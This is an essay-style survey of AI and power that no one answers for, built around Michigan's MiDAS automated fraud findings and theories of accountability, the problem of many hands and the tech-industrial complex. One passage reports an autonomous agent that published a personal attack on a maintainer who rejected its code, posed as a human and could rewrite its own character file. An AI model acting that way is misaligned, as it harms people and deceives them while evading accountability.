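# AI and power that no one answers for: firms, states and supra-national systems

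## What abstract power is, and what accountability requires

Abstract power is power that organisations exercise through rules, contracts, markets and technical systems, so that the people subject to it cannot identify a person who made the decision. Large firms, security agencies and international bodies all have some of it. Many writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to require human judgement, could make such power easier to exercise and harder to take back. Their argument draws on older work in political theory and public administration about what power is and how the powerful can be made to answer for using it. A dispute over unemployment benefits in Michigan illustrates most of these ideas.

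### The Michigan benefits case

Michelle Davison, of Flint, drew unemployment benefits in 2013 and again in 2014. Her former employer protested the later claim, saying she had quit voluntarily. In October 2014 an employee of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened an investigation, and the agency mailed a questionnaire to an address where, she later testified, she no longer lived. It received no answer. In December she phoned the agency with a new address, but it never resent the questionnaire. In January 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $6,222 plus a $740 penalty. Davison says she learned of this only when the agency took her federal tax refund. She appealed late, and won in May 2017. This account comes from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in a suit that Davison and four other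 claimants brought against officials and contractors.

The finding came from MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which went live in October 2013. It ran on "logic trees", chains of if-then rules. When an employer's wage records and a claimant's statements did not match, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If the claimant did not reply in time, the software found by default that she had lied on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the software issued a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds, with wage garnishment as the last step.

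It is hard to say who decided that Davison was a fraud. Staff names appear beside nearly every step in her file, and the agency's witness thought that an examiner had made the finding. But examiners worked from the same logic trees as the software, and the trees required a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered. FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS, coded rules that the agency supplied. CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project, had no authority to set policy and had advised that an examiner should review each decision the system proposed. MiDAS itself had no programming that could establish whether anyone intended to mislead.

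Responsibility was no easier to trace inside the agency. In 2021 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, again in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, examined each official's role. The director's name appeared on the forms under "authorized by", and she said she knew of no "issues" with the system. The head of policy testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had listened. The head of collections did not help decide who had committed fraud and could not stop collection.

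Each of these people and firms can say, in a narrow sense truthfully, that they did not judge Michelle Davison to be a liar. The agency chose the rule, but applying it did not require anyone to ask what she had intended. These denials did not satisfy the court, which held that being one of several contributors to an injury does not excuse a defendant from responsibility for causing it.

### Power to and power over

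Writers on power use the word in two senses. Power *to* is the ability to bring something about, such as building a bridge or paying benefits to a million people on time. Power *over* is the ability to get other people to do or put up with what they otherwise would not, which is roughly how the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957. The contractors' defence in Michigan rests on this distinction. They argued that they had the power to make a system work, but that the agency alone had power over claimants. Abstract power is mostly power *over*, exercised through many other people's power *to*, so this defence can often be made but is seldom quite convincing.

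The sociologist Michael Mann sorts power into four kinds by source. Ideological power comes from control over meaning and norms, as when a church settles what its members regard as right. Economic power comes from control over what people need to live, such as wages in a town with only one large employer. Military power is organised force, like that of an army occupying a province. Political power is the central, territorial authority of a state, which a tax office exercises when it sends out a bill. Holders of one kind can often use it to gain another, though the exchange isn't always favourable. When the Michigan agency garnished wages, it used political power to directly affect people's economic lives.

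Steven Lukes, a political theorist, instead distinguishes three dimensions of power by how visible its exercise is. In the most visible, two parties want different things and one prevails, as when the agency takes money that Davison wants to keep. The second, less visible, is control over what can be raised. CSG suggested that the agency cut back the answers on its questionnaire that led to a finding of no fraud, such as an option to say that an overpayment came from a mistake. Without that option, a claimant has a harder time making her case. The third is shaping what people believe and want, so that they never form a complaint. The Michigan record has no clear instance of this, but a claimant might assume that the computer must be right, and pay. This dimension is also the hardest to establish, because an observer who finds no conflict cannot easily tell whether power has shaped people's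 consent.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

People often use "accountable" to praise an official who is open and conscientious. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which someone can be made to answer for their actions. For abstract power, the mechanism is what matters, because an agency can ruin a person even when it means well.

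The standard definition of accountability as a mechanism comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union. It requires an actor and a forum, which is the person or body to whom the actor answers, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to a lost career. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition because they think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of consequences, even if no penalty is imposed, separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

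The definition excludes things that often pass for accountability. Publishing documents does not qualify, because no particular body has to read them or ask about them. Consulting the public beforehand does not qualify either, because accountability concerns what someone has already done. Michigan's Auditor General published a useful report on MiDAS in June 2015, but the halt to collection and the review of old fraud findings came from the settlement of a separate lawsuit.

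Accountability requires every element, including an actor to whom a complaint can be addressed. In the Michigan case, FAST in effect claimed that there was no such actor, arguing that it could not be liable under federal civil-rights law because MiDAS is not a "person". The court replied with a line from an earlier appeal, that MiDAS "did not create itself". The problem may be worse with newer AI systems. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that in some arrangements of people, software and institutions, no one could be the actor, and that no amount of effort helps until the arrangement changes.

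A forum can exist in law without being accessible to the person who needs it. Michigan law gave claimants several layers of appeal, ending in the state courts. The notices mentioned a 30-day limit but not the possibility of a late appeal for good cause. Some claimants learned of the finding only after the 30 days had passed. Claimants who called the collections unit with a question about appeals were told to hang up and dial another number.

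The agency also failed in its duty to explain. Its notices gave a reason for thinking that it had overpaid, for instance that the claimant had left a job voluntarily, but no reason for thinking that she had lied about it. The agency could not have given one, because a rule that treats silence as fraud produces no reason specific to the individual.

The case against the two supervisors who remained as defendants produced neither a judgement on whether they had acted wrongly nor consequences for them. Under the American doctrine of qualified immunity, officials owe no damages unless they broke clearly established law, and a court may rule on that question without first deciding whether they did anything wrong. A federal appeals court did so in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, as published by FindLaw. It found no earlier case that would have given the supervisors warning and declined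 to decide whether the forms were unconstitutional.

The court's reasoning is also the best case for the other side. By then only four people remained in the suit. The agency had sent all of them questionnaires and notices, none had lost benefits in mid-payment, and the agency took money from them only months or years later, with appeals open in the meantime. On that reading, a working forum existed and the claimants did not use it. Some had been careless. Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, admitted to deleting the agency's emails. The argument is fair for Cahoo but weaker for Davison, whose first notice came back to the agency undeliverable and who then supplied a new address.

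In July 2022, nearly nine years after MiDAS went live, the Michigan Supreme Court opened another route for claimants in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a suit against the agency itself. It held by four votes to three that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations where the law offers no other remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of affected workers at about 40,000.

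### Concentrated, diffuse and unaccountable

Writing about AI often conflates concentrated, diffuse and unaccountable power. Power is concentrated when few people or organisations can decide an outcome. It is diffuse when many people each contribute a little to a decision and no one of them makes it. It is unaccountable when some part of Bovens's relation is missing. None of these implies another. A prime minister with a large majority and an absolute monarch both hold concentrated power, but the prime minister can lose office at the next election, while the monarch answers to nobody. A surgical team's decisions are diffuse, but a patient can still sue the hospital.

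"Concentrated" and "diffuse" usually describe power at different levels, so the same power can be both. In Michigan, one agency held all the power over unemployment benefits, but inside that agency the power was spread across many people. One team drafted a form and its manager revised it, then it went to the legal department, the head of policy and finally the director. The manager could not recall anyone discussing whether the forms gave claimants due process. Scholars call this the problem of many hands, and they call a procedure built to absorb the blame an accountability sink.

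Power can also be diffuse between organisations. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was arrested in July 2025 and spent nearly six months in custody over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, though bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time. (Part of her detention also concerned unrelated probation violations.) Gulf News's *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that a West Fargo police investigator had run the photograph on a fake ID through facial-recognition software. Fargo detectives then wrongly assumed that the bank's surveillance pictures had gone through it too. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that Fargo's police chief said his department does not use the technology. West Fargo's chief said that the software had identified a "potential suspect". The vendor, Clearview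 AI, requires police to acknowledge that its results "are indicative and not definitive", according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Clearview supplies several law-enforcement agencies across the country, but the detective who receives a match decides whether to act on it. Lipps has sued the City of Fargo and its detective. Her complaint, as described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, notes that West Fargo's own policy forbade officers to rely on a match alone.

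The three problems need different remedies. Breaking up a dominant supplier reduces concentration but doesn't create a forum. A new regulator would provide one, but without reducing concentration. Diffusion is perhaps the easiest of the three to address, because Bovens's definition allows the actor to be an organisation, so a claimant who can sue an agency doesn't need to identify the clerk responsible.

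### Entrenchment

Entrenchment is a change that makes an existing distribution of power harder to reverse. It differs from concentration. A party that wins nearly every seat in a parliament has concentrated power, but it has not entrenched that power if the next election goes ahead as usual. A party with a bare majority can entrench itself without gaining any seats, by rewriting the electoral law in its own favour.

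AI can be expected to entrench power because it could end the dependence of powerful people on those who work for them. Governing, fighting or doing business on a large scale has required many workers, who could refuse, stall, leak or leave. Software does none of this unless someone has designed it to. Once it does the work, the people at the top no longer need to keep the people below them willing, and an organisation that has let its staff go may find it slow and expensive to change back.

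Michigan is a small, early example. In its audit, CSG criticized a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive, and recommended reversing that culture. In its request for proposals, which CSG helped to write, the state asked for a system able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The clerks' reluctance had been a check on the agency, though probably nobody had planned it as one, and automation bypassed it.

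The agency was still able to reverse the automation, though. It switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, less than two years after the launch, and the director said she ordered this because her staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Enough people still worked there to notice the problem. MiDAS was also crude, "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the court's words, and it could replace clerks only where a fixed rule could substitute for judgement. More capable systems could replace people in far more of the work, including the staff who would notice such problems.

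Writers who worry about unaccountable power disagree over who or what holds it, while sceptics reply that power remains dispersed. Some argue that large organisations and their technical systems spread every decision so widely that no one answers for it. Others extend President Eisenhower's warning about the arms industry to technology firms and security agencies, which in their view are growing into a single complex. A third group focuses on firms and international bodies whose reach exceeds that of any government able to check them. Theorists of gradual disempowerment expect people to gradually lose control of institutions, without anyone seizing power, as AI takes over the work that made people necessary. Still others think this focus on systems distracts from a more straightforward danger, that a small, identifiable group of people could use AI to take power for themselves.

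## The view that large systems leave no one to answer

The complaint that a large organisation can wrong people while nobody in it answers for the wrong is older than computing. Its best-known version comes from Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany in 1933. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) describes how her view of bureaucracy changed. In her early work, she described bureaucracy as the way European officials ruled India, Egypt and Algeria, outside the law and by personal power. Later she worried that in the administration of democracies, no official's personal will seemed to decide anything.

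In a 1969 essay in The New York Review of Books, Arendt wrote that in a fully developed bureaucracy a citizen with a grievance has nobody to argue with or put pressure on. She called this rule by Nobody, "a tyranny without a tyrant". She attributed it largely to size, because a bigger country needs more administration and administrators hold their power anonymously. In a passage from *On Violence*, the book that grew out of the essay, quoted by the blog Falltide, she recalls the traditional definition of tyranny as government that does not have to give an account of itself. Rule by Nobody fits that definition better than rule by a despot does, because under a despot there is at least someone to ask.

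Arendt still thought that people inside such a system could be guilty. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture that The Montréal Review reprinted in 2023, she objected to talk of collective German guilt because it protected the actual culprits: "where all are guilty, no one is." She thought this evasion fails in court, where judges try people, not systems or historical trends. If a defendant says he was only a cog, the court can ask why he became one or stayed one.

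Dennis Thompson, another political theorist, observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands and set out to solve it. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever sits at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. He proposed instead to ask what each official caused and whether that official acted freely and knowingly, and then to examine the excuses one at a time.

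Thompson (2014) later argued in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that whether we can hold an individual responsible depends largely on how we describe the harm. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage of an oil spill, but somebody skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. Likewise, nobody at Michigan's unemployment agency set out to accuse thousands of people wrongly, but someone approved the rule that treated silence as fraud. Thompson concedes that even after investigators have apportioned every individual fault behind a disaster, the faults add up to less than the harm.

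### Computers, structures and squirrels

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers had made it harder to find who was to blame, and listed four barriers to accountability. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, illustrates them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. The first barrier is that many hands were involved. The manufacturer's engineers had trusted software with safety checks that hardware performed in earlier models, and hospital technicians had got used to clearing frequent error messages. The second is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. One of the Therac-25's faults appeared only when a technician corrected a typing mistake quickly, so it was easy to regard as bad luck. The third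 is that people can blame the computer itself, often sincerely. The fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their products but use their licences to disclaim liability for what the products do. This last barrier is perhaps Nissenbaum's most important addition to Thompson, because it comes from terms written by lawyers rather than from complexity.

Thompson and Nissenbaum both look for somebody who did something wrong. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, described harms for which there may be no such person. Her example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother who has to move out because a developer has bought her building. Flats near her work cost too much, so she buys a car to live further away, and then cannot afford the three months' rent a new landlord wants as a deposit. She faces homelessness, although everyone she has dealt with has kept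 to the law and some have been kind. Young called this structural injustice, in which many people and firms, acting within accepted rules, together leave a whole group exposed to deprivation or domination.

Young argued that blame doesn't fit such a case, so responsibility should concern what people do next. In her view, everyone who takes part in the process shares a duty to change it, and the duty is heavier for those who have more power over the process or gain more from it. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, objected that blame for the past can't be dropped so easily. If people have a duty today and ignore it, next year they are to blame for having ignored it.

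Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, is more interested in how such systems work. One of his cases in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) concerns 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport without the right papers in April 1999, on their way from Beijing to Athens. The Dutch agriculture ministry ordered the airline, KLM, to destroy them, and KLM's staff fed them into an industrial shredder. After a public outcry, the airline apologised and called the order unethical, but maintained that its employees had acted correctly under the rules.

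It is hard to say who in this story decided to kill the animals. The employee at the shredder could not overrule a ministry. The official who issued the order was applying a general policy on animals without papers. Whoever wrote that policy was presumably thinking about disease rather than any particular animals. KLM's managers had a procedure for carrying out such orders, so they did not need to examine this one. Any of the senior people might have spared the animals if they had been standing beside the shredder, but nothing connected them to what happened there.

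Davies calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink, because the experience of the people a decision affects never gets back to anyone who could change it. His rule of thumb is that people are accountable for a decision to the extent that they can change it. By that test, the person the public meets, such as the airline employee at the gate of a cancelled flight, is nearly always the wrong person to blame. Passengers shout at the employee anyway, which spares more senior staff from their anger.

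### Arrangements that rule accountability out

The Dutch ministry could have rewritten its policy the next morning. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements involving AI are worse than this, because accountability within them is impossible to achieve, not just difficult. They compare being accountable to being a company director. An institution has to appoint a director, however expert the candidate, and it appoints people it expects to be able to do the job. Being accountable is a position of the same kind, and if nobody in an arrangement is able to fill it, a court or regulator has no one to hold to account.

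They built their account in three stages. A database search in March 2026 returned 472 publications on AI and unaccountability, and screening these and following citations left 15 papers. They then went back to 27 interviews they had recorded for a broader project with AI professionals (13 technical, 7 legal and 7 sociotechnical). Finally, they turned the resulting conditions into 20 questions and applied them to the public record on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (software that carries out long tasks for a user with little supervision).

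OpenClaw had already caused a small scandal. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for the programming language Python, and a maintainer of the library rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had been posing as a human "scientific coding specialist" on several sites, and for over a week nobody could identify the person who had set it running. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in the case:

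| Category | Conditions | Found in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spread within an organisation; spread between organisations; chains of models and agents that keep growing; market power | All four |
| Sanction incapacity | No legal personhood; no natural personhood; a flat assumption that nothing can sanction the actor | All three |
| Regulatory gap | Unclear or contested rules; practitioners out of touch with existing standards | Both |
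| Systemic ambiguity | Opaque outputs; untraceable causes | Both |
| Moral incapacity | An actor that cannot understand consequences or learn from them | Yes |
| Temporal rationalization | Decisions too fast for oversight; oversight that decays over time | Both |
| Accountability displacement | Deflecting blame; deferring to the machine; treating the AI as a person; responsibility without authority | All except deferring to the machine |
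| Ideological rationalization | Talk of AI as inevitable or ungovernable | No |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Profit or speed ahead of accountability | No |

Market power is the condition most directly relevant to abstract power. A company that controls enough of a market, or of the infrastructure under it, can escape rules that formally apply to it. Nguyen and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A dominant model provider can dictate terms to the businesses that build on its model. An infrastructure vendor shapes what accountability is technically possible, for instance by deciding what its systems record. A platform can write its own compliance standards, and one interviewee, a platform governance researcher, doubted how far anyone could hold a company to rules it had set for itself. In the OpenClaw case, Nguyen and colleagues point to OpenAI, which supplies core reasoning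 capability but is not accountable for what happens downstream.

Two other conditions are more specific to AI. The first, which they call recursive diffusion, is that models train other models and agents start sub-agents, so the list of contributors can grow faster than anyone can trace it. An OpenClaw agent can also edit the file that sets its character while it is running, so an investigator may be looking at a different agent from the one that did the damage. The second is moral incapacity. Punishment presupposes someone who can experience it and learn from it. The agent in the matplotlib case posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code elsewhere.

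The evidence is thinner than the count of 17 suggests. One member of the team coded all 27 interviews, though the others reviewed the codes in regular meetings. OpenClaw is a single case, and Nguyen and colleagues call it the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind, so they accept that its high score may partly reflect their choice of case. The evidence for market power consists of nine passages from the literature and four from the interviews. The scoring is also a little odd in places: they found no sign of profit coming before accountability, reasoning that OpenClaw is an open-source project without ordinary commercial pressure, yet they count the role of OpenAI, a sponsor of the project, as market power.

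"Unachievable" also needs qualifying, because Nguyen and colleagues grade their conditions by how much of an arrangement would have to change. A company can already fix diffusion internally by allocating responsibility clearly, while no arrangement can give a machine the capacity for remorse. Most conditions fall in between, and new rules or different incentives would fix them if someone could get them adopted. A total of 17 counts all of these equally, though some are more serious than others.

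### Whether the technology is a decoy

All 20 questions start from a particular AI system. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) think that critics who start there have often lost sight of the power that matters. They study what they call the Project of AI, a network of companies, financiers and politicians who are using AI to steer capital, data, labour and infrastructure towards themselves. They borrow the sociologist Manuel Castells's idea that the highest form of power in an information society is the power to make networks, that is, to decide who and what connects to whom.

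They use "decoy" to mean a debate that appears to challenge this network but leaves it alone or even helps it grow. They describe five such debates, about what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it. While commentators argue over how many jobs AI will replace, for example, some companies cite AI as the reason for ordinary restructuring and move the work offshore. Debate about regulation can also be a decoy. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license developers of AI models. Vertesi and colleagues don't assume he was sincere, and point out that established companies have often benefited from rules they helped write. They don't claim that anyone plans all of this, and note that well-meaning critics create some of the decoys.

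Firms in the network also reorganise under pressure. Uber's status as a "transportation network company" helped it avoid existing city regulations, and AI firms can move data-processing work to another country when a government starts asking questions. Vertesi and colleagues think even chief executives are the wrong people to pressure, because boards, investors and financiers constrain what they can do.

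This is a good explanation of how a company can make its product fairer without losing any of its power. But Arendt's objection to collective guilt applies to it. If power belongs to a network that re-forms whenever anyone interferes with part of it, and even its critics help to sustain it, then no one in particular is to blame. It's also hard to know what evidence would show that a given debate was *not* a decoy. In Michigan, close attention to the software revealed that silence counted as fraud, and led to the officials who had approved the rule. Vertesi and colleagues themselves propose specific remedies, such as higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement. They prefer the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which places duties on companies it designates as "gatekeepers", to the EU's AI Act, which in their view regulates AI as a technology and often leaves firms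 to assess their own risks.

### Groups that answer for themselves

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit accept that there may be no individual who made a decision, but deny that this means nobody made it. On their account, an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members, and a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows how this can happen.

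Suppose that three officials have to decide whether to penalise a benefits claimant. The law allows a penalty only if the agency overpaid her *and* she meant to mislead it. They vote as follows:

| | Did the agency overpay her? | Did she mean to mislead? | Should she pay a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

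Each official is consistent, but the majority positions are not: a majority finds that each condition for a penalty is met, yet a majority also opposes the penalty. The agency can vote on the penalty alone and let the claimant go, but then it can't give reasons for its decision, because its own findings support a penalty. Or it can vote on the two conditions, accept what follows, and penalise her although two of its three officials think it shouldn't.

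The result is starker if there is a third condition, such as that the agency acted within a time limit. If each of the three officials rejects a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the agency imposes the penalty even though none of them agrees with it.

That decision can't be attributed to the officials' own conclusions, because they all went the other way. It follows from findings that the agency adopted by its own procedure and can state, defend and revise. The problem isn't limited to this example. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee consistent results whatever the members believe. To act coherently over time, a group will therefore sometimes have to hold a view that most of its members reject.

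List and Pettit think a group that makes decisions is fit to answer for them when it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand what is at stake, and has enough control to act on that understanding. They also have a practical reason for holding groups responsible. If only individuals ever answered, people could escape responsibility by organising themselves so that each of them had an excuse.

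Pettit illustrates the point with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because English law then required proof that some senior individual was personally guilty. Convicting such a company of manslaughter remained close to unachievable, in Nguyen and colleagues' sense, until 2007, when Parliament created a new offence under which a jury can convict an organisation for the way its senior management ran its activities.

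Relying on group agency raises two difficulties. Thompson argues that if only the organisation answers, its members are either all to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did, and individuals still bear many of the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a related dispute over whether one can blame a group without treating its blameless members unjustly. A fine on a public agency, for instance, comes out of taxpayers' money.

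The other difficulty is that List and Pettit's reply is strong against the claim that nobody decides inside an organisation, but much weaker when the claim is about what happens between organisations. A group counts as an agent only if it has some procedure for forming and revising a view. Michigan's agency had such a procedure, but the housing market that failed Sandy does not, and neither does the loose assembly of contributors, plugin authors, model providers and users around OpenClaw.

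### Answerability without a culprit

Courts can also make someone answer without working out who was at fault. Under strict liability, a person who keeps or sells certain dangerous things must pay for the harm those things cause, however careful the person was. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts beneath the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water ran down the shafts and flooded the mine of his neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought the water onto his land for his own purposes. Fletcher therefore did not have to work out how much of the fault was the engineer's and how much the contractors'.

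Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that existing law can hold autonomous AI to account. AI systems have no legal personality and sanctions do not deter them, so he considers it a category mistake to apply legal norms to what they do. On his account, their power is neither legal nor illegal and lies outside the law's reach. But a reservoir has no legal personality either, and its owner can still be liable for the harm it causes. A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed similarly noted that the victim of a dog bite sues the owner. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that may have no owner whom a court can find, such as those that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and control their own funds there.

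Command responsibility plays a similar role in war. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, military commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Prosecutors must prove the crimes but need not identify each soldier who took part. Unlike strict liability, the doctrine requires the commander to be at fault for failing to act. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops he had sent abroad. The doctrine also differs from the political gesture of "taking responsibility". Thompson notes that leaders who do this publicly usually suffer little, and that the search for other people responsible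 often stops there.

AI makes the "should have known" part of this test harder to apply. Contreras (2026), in *War without accountability*, describes an operator who receives a target with a confidence level but may not learn which data led to it. She argues that responsibility in such a system still exists, but is divided among developers, analysts, operators, politicians and companies until it is very hard to enforce. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, goes further and treats the human overseer as an illusion that helps to legitimise systems too fast and complex for anyone to check. He cites an analyst in an Israeli military targeting unit who told a journalist that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A person in that position can sign for a decision without any real chance to refuse it. If the law makes that person answerable, it has probably created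 another accountability sink.

### What naming a bearer in advance can cure

Strict liability and command responsibility both settle in advance who will answer for a failure. Thompson wants governments to do the same with their own failures. He says investigators should separate individual mistakes from defects in an organisation's structure, and the government should then assign particular people to monitor that structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. He criticises the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 2001 for refusing to single out individuals. Its report listed things that had gone wrong without identifying who had failed to do what, and so gave little guidance on which posts to redesign. He admits that his solution to the problem of many hands involves adding more people, though with better-defined duties.

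This approach works best inside an organisation, or along a supply chain where the parties know one another. It would have spared Michelle Davison the argument among Michigan's officials and contractors about who had decided that she was a fraud. It also copes with the condition that Nguyen and colleagues consider furthest beyond remedy, which is that a machine can't feel remorse. Davison needed her tax refund back, not remorse from MiDAS. Nguyen and colleagues are right that liability regardless of fault only moves accountability to a human being, but that may be all that matters to someone who has lost money.

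Liability isn't enough for someone who wants an explanation. A company that can insure itself against damages may pay them for years without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing exclusively on liability overlooks useful aspects of responsibility, including the answerability that Nissenbaum cared about. Legislators can add a duty to give reasons. In Michigan, such a duty, if taken seriously, would have ruled out the default finding of fraud.

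The harmed person must also be able to find whoever is liable and prove the cause. Strict liability removes the need to show fault, but Fletcher still had to show where the water came from. Someone whose job applications fail because several employers' screening tools each mark her down slightly may never be able to prove the cause. A legislature could shift the burden of proof onto the companies, which helps if there is a definite loss and a short list of suspects. That would not have helped the matplotlib maintainer in the week when nobody knew who was running the agent. A rule that every agent must have a registered owner might have helped, if people had obeyed it.

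Structural injustice remains beyond the reach of liability, since a court would have no good reason to penalise anyone involved in Sandy becoming homeless, and cheaper housing would help her more than a lawsuit. Market power is a different obstacle. Nothing in legal theory prevents a parliament from holding a dominant AI company responsible for what others build on its models, and by Nguyen and colleagues' standards that should be far easier than giving a machine a conscience. In practice it may well be harder. Courts decided long ago who is responsible for reservoirs and dogs, but a parliament would have to assign responsibility to a powerful company over that company's objections.

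## The view that technology firms and the security state form one complex

A legislature is less likely to impose duties on a powerful AI company if its government relies on that company for defence and intelligence. Several writers think the United States is already in this position. They argue that its large technology firms and security agencies have grown into a complex, a lasting alliance whose members' shared interests shape policy without any one of them directing it.

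### From the power elite to the tech-industrial complex

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills described an earlier alliance among the leaders of the largest American corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch. He argued that they made the country's most important decisions, above all those on war and peace, while Congress mostly dealt with lesser matters. These leaders had similar upbringings and moved easily from one hierarchy to another, as when Charles Wilson left the presidency of General Motors in 1953 to run the Defense Department. Mills thought they agreed without needing to plot, because similar careers had shaped them and because their institutions depended on one another.

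Five years later President Eisenhower gave such an alliance its best-known name. His televised farewell of 17 January 1961, transcribed in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, contained two warnings. The famous one concerned arms. Before the Second World War, American manufacturers had switched to making weapons when needed, but the country now had a permanent arms industry and three and a half million people in its defence establishment. Eisenhower thought this was necessary, but he feared that the "military-industrial complex" would gain unwarranted influence over government, "whether sought or unsought".

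Eisenhower's other warning concerned research. Science had become so expensive that the federal government paid for a growing share of it. He warned that federal money could come to dominate the country's scholars and, conversely, that public policy could "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Companies now pay for most of the leading AI research themselves, which partly reverses the relationship he described. Federal money is therefore probably less of a threat to AI researchers than it was to physicists in 1961, while the risk of an expert elite capturing public policy is probably greater.

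Later writers have kept Eisenhower's formula but given a different account of what the partners exchange. Zuboff (2014) published *The New Military-Informational Complex and What You Should Wear* on her website, The Summons, soon after Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), where he was a contractor. She argued that the new element was data about ordinary people, which companies collect for profit and agencies turn into "weapons of mass detection". She concluded that nobody should expect governments to regulate the companies that supply their "information arsenal".

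Shawn Powers, a communication scholar, and Michael Jablonski, an attorney, wrote of an "information-industrial complex" in *The Real Cyber War* (2015) and extended the idea to foreign policy. They argued that the US campaign for a free and open internet abroad also secured markets for American firms and kept much of the world's data within reach of American agencies.

President Joe Biden adapted the phrase in his own farewell address in January 2025, warning of a "tech-industrial complex". He was concerned about a few very rich people, social media platforms that had given up fact-checking, and AI without safeguards, and said little about the armed forces. The day before, he had signed an order directing the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for AI data centres.

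### How each side comes to need the other

Coveri, Cozza and Guarascio (2024), in *Blurring Boundaries*, give the fullest account of how such an alliance would work, through a mechanism they call mutual dependence. They are economists at Italian universities who draw on theories of imperialism and on a Marxist tradition that treats military spending as support for large corporations. This inclines them to see an alliance, but most of the mechanism they describe doesn't rely on those theories.

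The military paid for much of the early work on semiconductors and the internet, and companies such as Amazon and Google later built their businesses on the results. By the 2010s the security agencies needed help with cloud computing, which means renting storage and processing in someone else's data centres, and later with AI. The companies were better at both, partly because governments can't match the salaries and share options that the companies offer. Engineers also learn much of what they know by running very large systems, so an agency can't acquire the skill from a manual. In 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency hired Amazon to build a cloud for the American intelligence agencies, in a ten-year deal worth $600 million.

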